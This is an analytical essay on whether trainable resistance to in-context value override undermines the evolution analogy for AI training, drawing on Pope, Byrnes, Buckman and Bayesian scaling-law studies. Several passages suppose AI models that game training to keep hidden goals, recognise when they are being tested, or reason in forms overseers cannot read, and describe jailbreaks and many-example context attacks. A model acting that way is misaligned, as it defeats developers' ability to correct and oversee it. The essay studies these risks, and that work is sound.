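# What Trainable Resistance to In-Context Override Implies for the Evolution Analogy for AI Training

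## Background: two levels of learning in evolution and in language models

The evolution analogy for AI training compares how developers produce an AI model with how natural selection produced animals and people. Some writers on AI risk use the analogy to predict what advanced AI systems will value. Critics reply that the two processes differ too much to support such predictions. The text given to a language model during use can change the values it expresses, and developers can train the model to reduce this effect. How this bears on the analogy depends on which part of AI training one matches to which part of evolution.

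### Training, weights and the context window

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each possible token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is too.

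Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and score its prediction of each next token. The score, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave that token one chance in two, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of text, but it has no settled character.

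Post-training turns this text-predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then have people compare replies and train it further to make the preferred kind more likely. At this stage, developers also teach the model much of what they want it to value, such as honesty or a refusal to help with crimes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it generates an answer.

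When people use the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed. What varies is the content of the context window, the text a language model can read at once when it produces its next words. The window may hold the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents and the model's own earlier replies. One can write the whole arrangement as

*p*(next token | context, weights)

and the two terms after the bar correspond to two ways of changing what a model does. In-weights learning is a lasting change in behaviour that training stores in the weights. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from what the model reads in its context window, with the weights unchanged.

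Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a simple example of in-context learning in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). A model given a list of house sizes and prices, then a new size, will estimate the new price, even though that list was not in its training data. In a new conversation without the list, the model can no longer use those prices.

The two kinds of learning also differ in how much detail they keep. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, compares knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" and the context window to working memory. A model answering questions about a book from its weights will be roughly right, but it does much better with the chapter in its context. Patel says that the weights of one version of Llama 3, an open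 model from Meta, hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token it reads, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, and a model may make little use of much of it. Still, they make it less surprising that a few pages of context can sometimes outweigh a great deal of training.

### An example: music and values

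Context can change a model's expressed values (the preferences shown in its answers and actions) even when nobody intends it to. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT a values questionnaire after it had read text unrelated to values, such as Wikipedia paragraphs about music genres. They didn't argue with the model or ask it to play a part, yet while some of its answers held steady, others changed by statistically significant amounts. Swapping jazz for gospel, for instance, greatly changed how highly the model rated "stimulation", the value people place on novelty and excitement.

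That model is old, but the effect persists in newer ones. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that in-depth reading on a topic could substantially change the stated beliefs of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted only slightly, which the paper attributes to their limited ability to learn from long contexts. A model whose values barely change may therefore hold them firmly, or it may be taking in little of what it reads. The study also found that stated beliefs settled fairly early in a conversation while behaviour kept changing, so a questionnaire alone can miss part of the effect.

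A model's answers can also vary without any change in context. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked two models the same questions five times each at a setting meant to keep randomness low. On a subjective task, choosing an emoji to fit a message, more than half the questions drew inconsistent answers. To show that reading changed a model's values, an experimenter therefore has to find a shift larger than this variation.

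Their main study covered 106 models, with 150,000 queries to each. They treat expressed values as the joint product of the weights, the context and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. They report that answers vary with small changes of wording, but around a stable centre. A one-line prompt can change some values, while others change only with retraining, so text in the context window can't make a model express just any values. How much a given text will shift a given value is an empirical question. Researchers have also directly measured persona drift, a model's gradual movement away from its trained character during a conversation.

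### Evolution and lifetime learning

Biology also has two processes that work at different speeds. Individuals differ in their genes, some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the genes of those that leave more become more common. Over many generations, this shapes bodies and brains. Some abilities are nearly complete at birth. In Karpathy's example, a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born. Other abilities are learned. A rat that works out a maze, or a child who has once touched a hot stove, changes its behaviour within a single life, using a brain that its genes made possible, but the genes don't change. As Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), what a generation of animals learns is lost when that generation dies.

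The outer process slowly shapes a learner, and the inner process is the fast learning that the learner then does. In biology, natural selection is the outer process and lifetime learning is the inner one.

People who worry about AI cite this history because natural selection favoured one thing, inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives), but produced people who want food, sex, friendship and many other things, and who rarely think about their genes. While humans lived as their ancestors had, those wants led to offspring often enough. Then humans became able to remake their surroundings, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk whose 2022 essays Byrnes reviews in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), expect AI training to go the same way.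 They argue that false beliefs get corrected because predictions based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects a goal that merely happened to fit the cases seen in training. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, as Byrnes summarises them, dispute this reading of the human case. They answer that humans have not died out, that most still want children, and that evolution has worked rather well by the standard of genetic fitness.

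### Two ways to draw the analogy

Everyone in this argument agrees that AI training involves an outer process and an inner one, but they disagree about which is which.

Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and in-context learning to human learning. He points out that training a network differs from human learning in several ways. Training needs far more text than any person ever sees, and it stops before use begins, while people keep learning throughout their lives. Teaching a network one new skill can wreck another, and a network needs a large dataset to acquire what a person can learn from a handful of examples. In Buckman's comparison, pretraining encodes a huge quantity of text in the weights, much as evolution encoded ancestral experience in DNA. The model then adapts quickly to what it reads, as a person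 adapts to what happens in life. The two processes are also mathematically related. Under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, so evolution also takes small steps in the direction of local improvement, though gradient descent computes that direction far more efficiently.

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), also treat training as evolution. They liken prediction error to selection pressure and each gradient step to a small mutation. The mutation comparison is loose because mutations are blind, while a gradient step is computed to reduce error. They also call the network's architecture, which engineers design, a "digital genome". This places the genome outside the weights, which brings them partway to the rival view.

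Steven Byrnes (2021) presents a rival view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He pairs the human genome with the code that engineers write to train and run a model, and a human lifetime of learning with the training itself. A trained model then corresponds to an adult. His analogy leaves out evolution because engineers do its job.

| In biology | Buckman | Byrnes |
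|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training by gradient descent | Engineers at work, perhaps with an automated search over a few settings |
| Genome | Weights | Code for training and running the model |
| Lifetime learning | In-context learning | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the model behaves, given what it has read | How the trained model behaves |

Much of Byrnes's case rests on the difference in size between the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, and the outer layer of the brain, which has more than 100 trillion connections. Byrnes concedes that connections do not translate neatly into stored information, but argues that the gap is so wide that nearly everything a person knows must come from learning during life. On this view, evolution gave people a way of learning and some instincts but hardly any knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge.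 Buckman partly agrees and lists this as a way in which the older comparison fits better, because large models have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn.

Patel raises the same objection with Karpathy, then suggests that pretraining might also produce the ability to learn, and in that respect resemble evolution. Karpathy replies that pretraining both stores facts and builds the internal machinery for in-context learning. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", the version that engineers can run. Amodei places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

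The other crux is how much learning a context window can support. Byrnes, writing about the route to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), doubted that the language models of 2021 could keep building new understanding without changes to their weights, if only because their context windows were finite. But Byrnes also wrote that the evolution analogy "would plausibly be OK after all" if training produced a system that starts with plenty of knowledge and can then extend it indefinitely by itself. Context windows have grown a great deal since, and Amodei speaks of models that learn and adapt very well across a million tokens. In a 2025 essay, however, Byrnes still judges learning within a context window to be far more limited than learning through the weights. As in-context learning becomes longer and richer, a conversation becomes more like a lifetime and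 Buckman's pairing fits better.

This report does not need to choose between the two mappings, because in-context override bears on evolution mainly under one of them. In-context override occurs when text in the context window makes a model act against values that training gave it. If training is a lifetime, override resembles an adult being talked out of a principle, which may be worrying but has little to do with evolution. If training is evolution and the context window holds the lifetime, override resembles learning that overturns what a creature inherited. Resistance is how little a model's expressed values change under a given amount of contrary context, and developers can raise it by further training. If training can set how far context rewrites a model's values, does that make AI training less like evolution or more like it?

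## The argument: what resistance to context would prove about evolution and training

If training can set how far a conversation moves a model's values, developers seem to have a power over AI models that natural selection never had over people. Whether that power matters depends on why human values diverged from genetic fitness. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the reasons were specific to evolution, and most of the premises for an argument from resistance come from Pope's account.

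### Pope's three conditions

Pope argues against the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes capable across many fields and the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. People who expect this often cite human history, in which natural selection produced brains slowly and human abilities then grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope explains the speed of that change by assuming that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of this learning through culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, humans advanced so quickly because they stopped losing all of that learning at death. AI developers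 have no comparable waste to eliminate, since they already put most of their computing budget into training one large model rather than splitting it among millions of tiny ones.

To get a sharp left turn for the same reasons, Pope argues, a developer would have to do all of the following:

1. Build an inner learner whose own objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process has. (Optimization power is, roughly, the number and quality of the steps by which a process improves something.)
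3. Let it run freely, with no supervision, limits or interventions from the outer process.

In the human case, the inner learner is the brain. Its objective is some mix of predicting sensory input and obtaining internal rewards, neither of which refers to genetic fitness. Pope adds in a footnote to the supervision condition that evolution does not intervene when a person's learning seems to be heading away from behaviour that promotes fitness. If someone takes a vow of celibacy, for example, natural selection does not correct what they learn afterwards. They leave no children, and any genes that made the vow more likely become very slightly rarer.

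One reader objected that things could go wrong even if an inner learner did not operate without correction. It might run so fast that corrections arrive too late, or behave during training in ways that make them less effective. Pope replied that the condition mostly reflects the human case, in which evolution took no corrective action, and that developers can choose how many steps of supervision to apply for each step a model takes in use and intervene whenever they want. In practice, though, a popular model may write many millions of replies between rounds of training, so the objection about speed still has some force.

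### Acting on behaviour directly

Pope's other main claim concerns what the outer process acts on. One can write the human case as

values = *L*(genes, environment)

where *L* stands for a lifetime of learning. Selection changes the genes, the genes set up learning rules and reward circuits, and these produce values out of whatever the environment offers. The same genes in different surroundings give different values. For this reason Pope denies that modern people are a trained system that has met unfamiliar inputs. They are fresh copies of the system, and each has learned from the start in a new environment. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights that compute a model's behaviour, with no separate childhood in between.

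Pope has also sketched what a developer would have to do to copy the human arrangement:

1. Create a population of untrained models.
2. Train them with a reward function *F*.
3. Score the trained models on a different criterion, *C*.
4. Adjust *F* so that the next population will score better on *C*, and start again.

Here *C* corresponds to genetic fitness and *F* to the brain's reward circuits. *F* may reward things that were only correlated with a high score on *C*, just as the brain rewards sex rather than the number of grandchildren. If the developer then raises a new population in new surroundings with the old *F*, that population may do badly on *C*. Ordinary training involves no such search. According to a passage quoted in *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, developers choose an AI's training data and the reward for each of its actions, and evolution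 could do neither.

In an earlier post, Pope argued that the way people acquire values during their lives is much more informative about AI than evolution is. Pope roughly estimated that 60 per cent of the relevant evidence came from human learning and 4 per cent from evolution, with the rest from fields such as economics and machine learning. Pope later gave more weight to machine learning.

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, joined Pope in turning these points into a general case for optimism in *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent and describes AI systems as "white boxes". Nate Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a network's weights is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope answered in the discussion of Soares's piece that the white-box point had almost nothing to do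 with understanding. A white-box method, such as gradient descent, uses a system's internals to calculate which changes would improve it, while a black-box method, such as natural selection, tries variants and keeps the ones that do better. Pope claims that white-box methods give better control even when their user has no idea how the network works.

Belrose and Pope argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* disputes this, arguing that a capable system with almost any goal could see that it needs a high score in training, so gradient descent would improve its skill at scoring and leave the goal unchanged. That is a problem for any argument from resistance, because resistance measures expressed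 values, and a model could give steady answers under pressure without holding the values those answers express.

### The argument in steps

One can argue from Pope's premises that trainable resistance counts against the evolution analogy. This argument is a reconstruction, and its wording is not quoted from anyone.

1. **Cause:** Human values came apart from genetic fitness partly because natural selection could not supervise, limit or correct what people learned during their lives.
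2. **Mapping:** In AI, training corresponds to natural selection, and learning within the context window corresponds to learning within a lifetime.
3. **Resistance:** Developers can train a model so that contrary text in its context window changes its expressed values less.
4. **Reach:** Training can therefore limit the learning that happens after it.
5. **Conclusion:** AI training lacks one of the features that caused the human failure, so the human failure is no evidence that AI training will fail for the same reasons.

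The argument works if any one of Pope's conditions fails, since a developer would have to meet all of them to repeat the human case. It also allows that AI training could fail for reasons that don't apply to the human case. The problem is that "limit" could mean two things. An outer process might set a limit in advance on how a learner will respond to experience, or it might examine what the learner has picked up and correct it. For example, a parent can raise a child to be wary of strangers, which is a preset limit, or walk over when a stranger starts talking to the child, which is a correction.

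Resistance is a limit that training sets in the weights before the conversation begins, and training makes no corrections during the conversation. Pope's footnote, however, is about correction. If **Cause** means only that evolution made no corrections, resistance does not show that AI differs. **Cause** could also mean that evolution set no limits on learning at all. Resistance would then show a difference, but that claim about evolution is false because genes restrict what animals learn.

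The argument is somewhat stronger when it rests on how developers produce resistance. They find or invent a conversation in which the text swayed the model, choose the reply it should have given, and adjust the weights to make that reply more likely. The adjustment improves only later conversations, much as selection improves only later generations. But it depends on which message swayed the model and what the model wrote in response, while natural selection depends only on how many descendants each individual left. If resistance is evidence of a real difference between training and evolution, this difference in information is the main reason.

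Developers can also have people or programs watch a conversation and stop it when it goes wrong. Doing so would be correction in the full sense of Pope's footnote, and it would work just as well on a model with no resistance to context.

### Genes limit learning too

A defender of the evolution analogy can accept every claim about resistance to context and say that the analogy predicted it. Animals inherit biases that make some associations much easier to learn than others, which biologists call prepared learning. A process that shapes a learner often shapes what it learns later. On this view, a model trained to be hard to talk out of honesty is like an animal whose genes make it hard to teach a certain habit.

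*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* makes a related point in reply to Belrose and Pope's observation that raising children seems harder than training a friendly AI, yet people manage it routinely. The post argues that children are born wired to want much the same things as their parents, such as chocolate and cooperation. An alien child wired to value sorting pebbles may learn your language when rewarded, but still care about pebbles as much as ever. The post also says evolution has "white-box" access to human architecture, which is wrong in Pope's sense of the term, since natural selection never calculates which change to a gene would help. But the example doesn't depend on that claim, only on the observation that inherited wiring can hold up against a good deal of later teaching.

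The best answer on Pope's side is that genes limit learning crudely and imprecisely. Nobody can measure an animal's genetic fitness during its life, because fitness depends on descendants who do not yet exist. Selection therefore favoured circuits that reward earlier steps, such as eating and sex. Pope argues that selection could not have favoured people who cared about fitness itself, because no ancestral human had the concept, so there was no variation in this trait to select on. A language model, however, is trained on many books that discuss honesty before post-training starts. Developers can then target honesty specifically, test it under pressure and train on the failures.

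This answer identifies a difference between the two processes, but it also gives up the idea that resistance alone is enough to count against the analogy. Resistance would count against it only if developers could aim it precisely at values they chose. Even then, a difference in the amount of feedback may not settle the matter. One reader, whom Pope's essay had persuaded to drop the usual evolution analogies, admitted to occasionally changing their mind about whether that difference matters.

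### Override that training leaves behind

Training may also reduce in-context override without removing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that two kinds of contrary text each changed a model's behaviour in 60 conversations out of 100. After training on the first kind, the figure drops to 5 for that kind but only to 50 for the other. People who fear a repeat of the human story would compare the result for the second kind to the effect of contraception on inherited wants.

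Much of the remaining override comes from jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get a model past its training. Belrose and Pope reply that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI, so its success shows only that the user has taken control from the developer. Pope compares the exchange to ping-pong, since developers retrain the model, users find a new prompt, and the model follows whichever technique came last. Nobody watching ping-pong would conclude that the balls have an inner tendency to reverse direction. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* concedes part of this and notes that people worried about extinction do not base their case on jailbreaks.

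The comparison works less well for values than for control. When a model is in use, the context always comes after training. If the latest influence tends to win, what the model has just read will tend to override its training until the developers next intervene. Override can also happen without an opposing player trying to take control. For example, paragraphs about music changed a model's answers to a values questionnaire, so the values it expressed depended on what it happened to read.

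Pope's better reply is that developers can add each new kind of failure to the next round of training, whereas evolution had no comparable way to respond to contraception. This seems right for everyday failures, but it offers little comfort about the ones that most concern Soares, since, as *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* puts it, a fatal mistake leaves no chance to "retrain, and try again." Developers also need to see a failure before they can repair it. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* doubts that they can produce every dangerous situation in advance, because a sufficiently intelligent system might recognise that it is being tested.

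Pope and one of his critics disagree more deeply about how a model will behave outside the contexts it was trained on. The critic argues that evolution's two-level structure is irrelevant, because many patterns that coincide in a training set separate elsewhere, and most ways of fitting the data will then follow the wrong one. On this view, any selection process would have this problem unless something favoured the right pattern. Pope expects that training a model to do something in certain circumstances mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances. The two predictions differ most for contexts moderately unlike the training set, which an experimenter can check by withholding some kinds of contrary text during training and using them only in the final test.

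### Whether a conversation is a lifetime

The argument so far assumes **Mapping**, the premise that a conversation corresponds to a lifetime. Pope doesn't accept it. When a critic brought up in-context learning, Pope explained that the inner learner in the three conditions meant the brain's own rules for updating itself, not human intelligence or anything like learning from a prompt. The nearest counterpart in AI is the training process, which developers run themselves. On that view, developers supervise the inner process constantly, so the condition about supervision fails regardless of what measurements of resistance show.

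The condition about optimization power seems to fail as well. Pope suggests that anyone who suspects they have accidentally built an evolution-style learner should look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer process does. A language model in use does not update its weights at all. Even if each token it reads counts as a learning step, a long context holds about a million tokens, while training covers trillions. Training, the slow process, therefore gets millions of times more material than any one conversation, which is the reverse of the human case.

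A commenter on LessWrong, where Pope published the essay, drew the opposite comparison, much as Buckman does. The commenter likened training to an evolutionary history of many lifetimes, which matter only through their effect on how the model interprets what it reads. In this comparison, the present lifetime is whatever happens inside the network as it reads its prompt. The outside operators don't carry out that part, but they can "run more generations", often in environments they have picked for the purpose. The commenter added that the match is loose, since gradient descent is more like one individual deciding how to evolve than like a population.

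Resistance is easy to explain if training is like evolution. Training a model on hostile conversations would then be like running more generations in a hostile environment, and we would expect later generations to cope with it better.

Pope had an independent reason to doubt that learning from a prompt is comparable to learning over a lifetime. In 2023, Pope judged that prompting works best in situations close to those a model has already seen, while training can teach it to handle new ones. For example, a text-only model classifies images very badly when given a few examples in its prompt, but training can make it good at the task. If that still holds, learning from a prompt is a poor analogue of lifetime learning, though context windows have grown enough since 2023 that the judgement needs rechecking.

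Pope's own account of the human case also gives the commenter some support. Pope says that human values shifted because each generation consists of fresh learners with much the same genes and different experiences. Each new conversation likewise starts from the same weights and supplies different text. So to the extent that a model learns from its context, conversations have the structure that Pope blames for the shift in human values.

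A later exchange on the same forum raised the problem in a newer form. Many models now write a chain of thought, a long stretch of working, before they answer. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers. A reader asked whether extremely long chains of thought on hard problems did not come close to meeting Pope's three conditions. The reply gave two differences:

- Training can change the weights according to what the chain of thought contains, whereas evolution cannot write an organism's experiences into its offspring's genes, leaving aside some epigenetic effects.
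- The model does not start again from nothing after each chain. It keeps whatever it has learned about human values.

The person who replied also expected the first difference to shrink. Human language is probably not the best medium for every kind of problem, so developers may let models reason in an internal form that people can't read. Supervisors would then see little besides the final answer. Such a system would come closer to meeting the condition about supervision, no matter how well its stated values held up against contrary text.

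The argument from resistance is not available to someone who shares Pope's mapping, because on that mapping resistance is not evidence about evolution, though such a person has other grounds for rejecting the analogy. People who treat a conversation as a lifetime can use the argument, but they must then explain why a trained limit on learning differs from an inherited one. The argument is most useful as a reply to people who hold the commenter's view and also believe that the outer process has no influence over the inner one.

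### When resistance counts as evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Pope dismisses the human case too easily. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* answers an essay that had won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Mowshowitz objects that Pope would discard a historical example once people understand its mechanism and find that it does not apply directly to AI, a standard that sceptics do not propose for evidence in general.

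Pope defended the standard in terms of probability. A sharp left turn in humans would be strong evidence for a general law that learning systems undergo such events if it was almost certain under that law and almost impossible otherwise. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because evolution is wasteful in a particular way. If so, the human case is no evidence for the law.

The same reasoning applies to resistance, and it cuts against the argument reconstructed above. Call the claim that training governs in-context learning in ways that evolution could not govern lifetime learning the *reach view*. Call the claim that training limits in-context learning much as genes limit lifetime learning the *gene view*. A finding changes the odds between them by this rule:

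odds after = odds before × P(finding | reach view) / P(finding | gene view)

If the two probabilities are equal, the odds stay where they were, however striking the finding may be.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Assuming the reach view and the gene view start out equally likely, if the chance of finding at least some trainable resistance is 0.95 on the reach view and 0.90 on the gene view, finding it raises the probability of the reach view from 50 per cent to about 51. A more demanding result would be that resistance trained on some kinds of contrary text also holds against very different kinds. If the chance of that result is 0.6 on the reach view and 0.2 on the gene view, finding it would raise the probability of the reach view from 50 per cent to 75 per cent, and looking for it without finding it would lower that probability to about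 33 per cent.

People will disagree about these numbers, and someone who thinks genes produce very general resistance to experience would put the 0.2 much higher. But a useful test must be one that either view could fail. The table lists some candidate tests.

| What to test | Likelier on the reach view | Likelier on the gene view |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts unlike those in training | Resistance carries over | Resistance drops sharply |
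| Choice of value | Developers can make almost any chosen value resistant | Only values that earlier training already favoured become resistant |
| Repair of a new failure | A few examples fix it and others like it | Each fix covers little beyond its own case |
| Use of information | Training on the text of failed conversations works far better than picking the best of many models by their results | Both methods work about equally well |

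An experimenter would also have to check that the resistant model still learns normally from harmless text. Otherwise the training may only have made the model worse at using its context, and its resistance would be little evidence about its values.

Even a clear result would leave the larger dispute open. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that disagreements about how AI systems will behave after a sharp left turn "cannot be resolved by observing" today's language models, because the turn has not happened yet. Byrnes has also pointed out that a system that keeps learning by itself, as people do, is no longer quite the system its developers tested. Resistance in present models can help decide between the reach view and the gene view for those models, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen to a system that could work out new ideas for months without supervision.

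The length of the test also matters. A model may resist a single contrary message because the unwanted behaviour was very unlikely to begin with, or because each message makes it only slightly more likely. A short test can't distinguish these cases, but the two kinds of model may behave very differently after a thousand messages.

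## Theory: the starting point of a value and how fast context moves it

The best-developed theory of how the effect of contrary text builds up treats in-context learning as Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability as evidence comes in. On this account, a model can produce several kinds of behaviour, and each has a prior probability, which is its probability before the context contains anything relevant. Suppose a model can write as a polite shop assistant or a rude one. With an empty context window, the polite style is far more likely. But a rude assistant is more likely than a polite one to write a rude reply, so each rude reply in the context raises the odds that the next will be rude too.

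Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained why training on text might produce in-context learning. Most documents keep to one subject and style, so predicting the next word well requires working out what kind of document it is. Predicting what follows a prompt full of examples requires the same inference. They proved that, under certain conditions, in-context learning arises when the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random generators that emit symbols as they move between hidden states.

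### The formula

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula that can be fitted to a model's behaviour. It covers any number of behaviours. With just two, an unwanted one (u) and the one that training favours (t), it is

p(n) = (ρᵤ·Pᵤ^(Kn+1) + ρₜ·Pₜ^(Kn+1)) / (ρᵤ·Pᵤ^(Kn) + ρₜ·Pₜ^(Kn))

Here p(n) is the probability that the model gives to one more example of the unwanted behaviour after reading n of them. The other symbols are:

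- ρᵤ and ρₜ, the prior probabilities of the two behaviours.
- Pᵤ and Pₜ, the per-example likelihoods. Pᵤ is how probable an example of the unwanted behaviour would be if the model were following that behaviour, and Pₜ is how probable the same example would be if the model were behaving as trained.
- K, the efficiency coefficient, which sets how much one example counts. Long or informative examples have a higher K.

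The two terms on the bottom line are the weights of the two behaviours. Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm gives a simpler form:

log-odds after n examples = log(ρᵤ/ρₜ) + n × K × log(Pᵤ/Pₜ)

The first term is the starting point, which is how likely the behaviour is before any contrary context. Each further example adds K × log(Pᵤ/Pₜ). This rate of change depends on how much better the unwanted behaviour predicts the text than the trained behaviour does. If both predict it equally well, the logarithm is zero and no amount of the text has an effect. A developer might therefore lower the rate by training on conversations in which good replies follow contrary text, until such text no longer predicts bad replies.

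p(n) also has a ceiling, Pᵤ, which it approaches as n grows. A model that is bad at some behaviour will therefore stay bad at it even when the context has made that behaviour almost certain.

### A worked example

Suppose the odds against an unwanted behaviour are 1,000 to 1 and each example in the context doubles the odds in its favour. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, so after about 10 examples the behaviour is as likely as not. A developer could raise that number to about 20 in two ways. One is to make the behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start, so that the odds against it are 1,000,000 to 1. The other is to keep the starting odds and halve the rate in log-odds, so that each example multiplies the odds by about 1.41 instead of 2.

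| Change made by training | After 10 examples | After 20 examples | After 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About even | 1,000 to 1 in favour | 1.1 billion to 1 in favour |
| Start at 1,000,000 to 1 against | 1,000 to 1 against | About even | 1.1 million to 1 in favour |
| Halve the rate | 31 to 1 against | About even | 1,000 to 1 in favour |
| Cut the rate to zero | 1,000 to 1 against | 1,000 to 1 against | 1,000 to 1 against |

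The model with the lower starting point is safer in short conversations, but the model with the lower rate is safer in long ones, so a tester who stops at 10 examples would pick the wrong model for a 40-example conversation.

Lowering the starting point quickly becomes impractical, because doubling the number of examples needed means squaring the initial odds. A window of a million tokens holds about 20,000 examples of 50 tokens each. At one doubling per example, a model that relied on its starting point alone would need initial odds of 2^20,000 to 1, a number with about 6,000 digits. Only controlling the rate protects at every length, but halving it isn't enough. The rate has to be zero or shrink so fast as the conversation goes on that the total evidence never passes some limit.

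Real models seem to give later examples less weight. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models the log-odds as b + γN^(1−α), where b is the starting point, N is the number of examples, and a larger α means evidence accumulates more slowly. If α were 0.5 and the first example still doubled the odds, the unchanged model above would need 100 examples instead of 10, and either of the two partial fixes would raise that to 400. The total evidence would still grow without limit, as it does whenever α is below 1.

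Their experiments are also useful because they concern something close to values. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning, then asked whether it would make another statement of that kind. At the same time, they added a fixed vector to the model's internal activity (activation steering). Steering moved the whole learning curve to the left or right, much as a change in the starting point should. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and predictions of how many examples it took for the persona to take over were almost as accurate. The starting point and the evidence therefore behave like separate quantities that add together, at least for this model and these questions.

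### What post-training changed in Arora's experiments

Arora and colleagues used their law to study which of its terms post-training alters. They began with small GPT-2-style models, with up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters, whose training data they controlled. The data came in equal shares from five hidden Markov models, following a recipe by Xie and colleagues. Models with at least three layers learned in context. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected from the equal shares of data. The researchers also fitted the law to the first 5 per cent of each learning curve and used it to predict the rest. Its error was 0.049 of the average value, against 0.062 for the best of three rival formulas.

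They then post-trained the models in two ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** continued the training on text from only one of the five generators. A small amount changed the priors strongly but left the model's knowledge of the other generators mostly intact. Heavier fine-tuning damaged that knowledge as well. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted.
- **Preference tuning** used direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred text came from the favoured generator and the rejected text from one of the other four. This changed the likelihoods for all five generators, even lowering them for the favoured one, and all the formulas fitted worse as it went on.

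Post-training sometimes changed the likelihoods, even in these toy models. In the formula, a lower Pᵤ reduces both the ceiling and the rate if Pₜ and K stay the same.

The tests on real models used seven instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 50 long prompts for each combination of model and dataset. The Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for rival formulas not based on Bayes, so it described the curves about as well as they did.

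Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which had only pretraining, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its post-trained version, on tests that included harmful requests and three personality questionnaires. Post-training had lowered the prior of the harmful behaviour, but in both models the fitted probability of that behaviour still rose with enough examples in the context, until it levelled off. They conclude that post-training did not reduce the behaviour's learnability, and suggest that instruction tuning may have used too little computing power, compared with pretraining, to do so.

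The levelling-off doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model whose rate had halved would also reach that level eventually, so the result shows that the rate stayed above zero, but not that it stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and developers have put far more into post-training since then.

### Tests since 2024

The clearest later support comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*. They trained small transformers to predict labels of 0 or 1 for 16 positions on a line. In most sequences, the labels switched from 0 to 1 at some point and stayed there, but in a quarter they later switched back. They then trained one group of models for another 20,000 steps on data without the switch-back sequences, which cut the prior of the switch-back rule from 0.25 to about 1 in 25 million.

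The models still responded to evidence almost exactly as an ideal Bayesian learner with that tiny prior would. They took up the rare rule only seven steps later than a learner with the original prior. Because 92 per cent of labels were correct and 8 per cent were flipped, one informative label could multiply the rule's odds by 11.5, so about seven could make up for odds 8 million times lower. Training therefore moved the starting point and left the rate almost unchanged.

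A second treatment rewarded the models for putting high probability on the correct label. It made their log-odds eight to ten times larger but left the prior unchanged. If training increases the starting point and the rate by the same factor, the crossover comes after the same number of examples, but the behaviour changes more suddenly.

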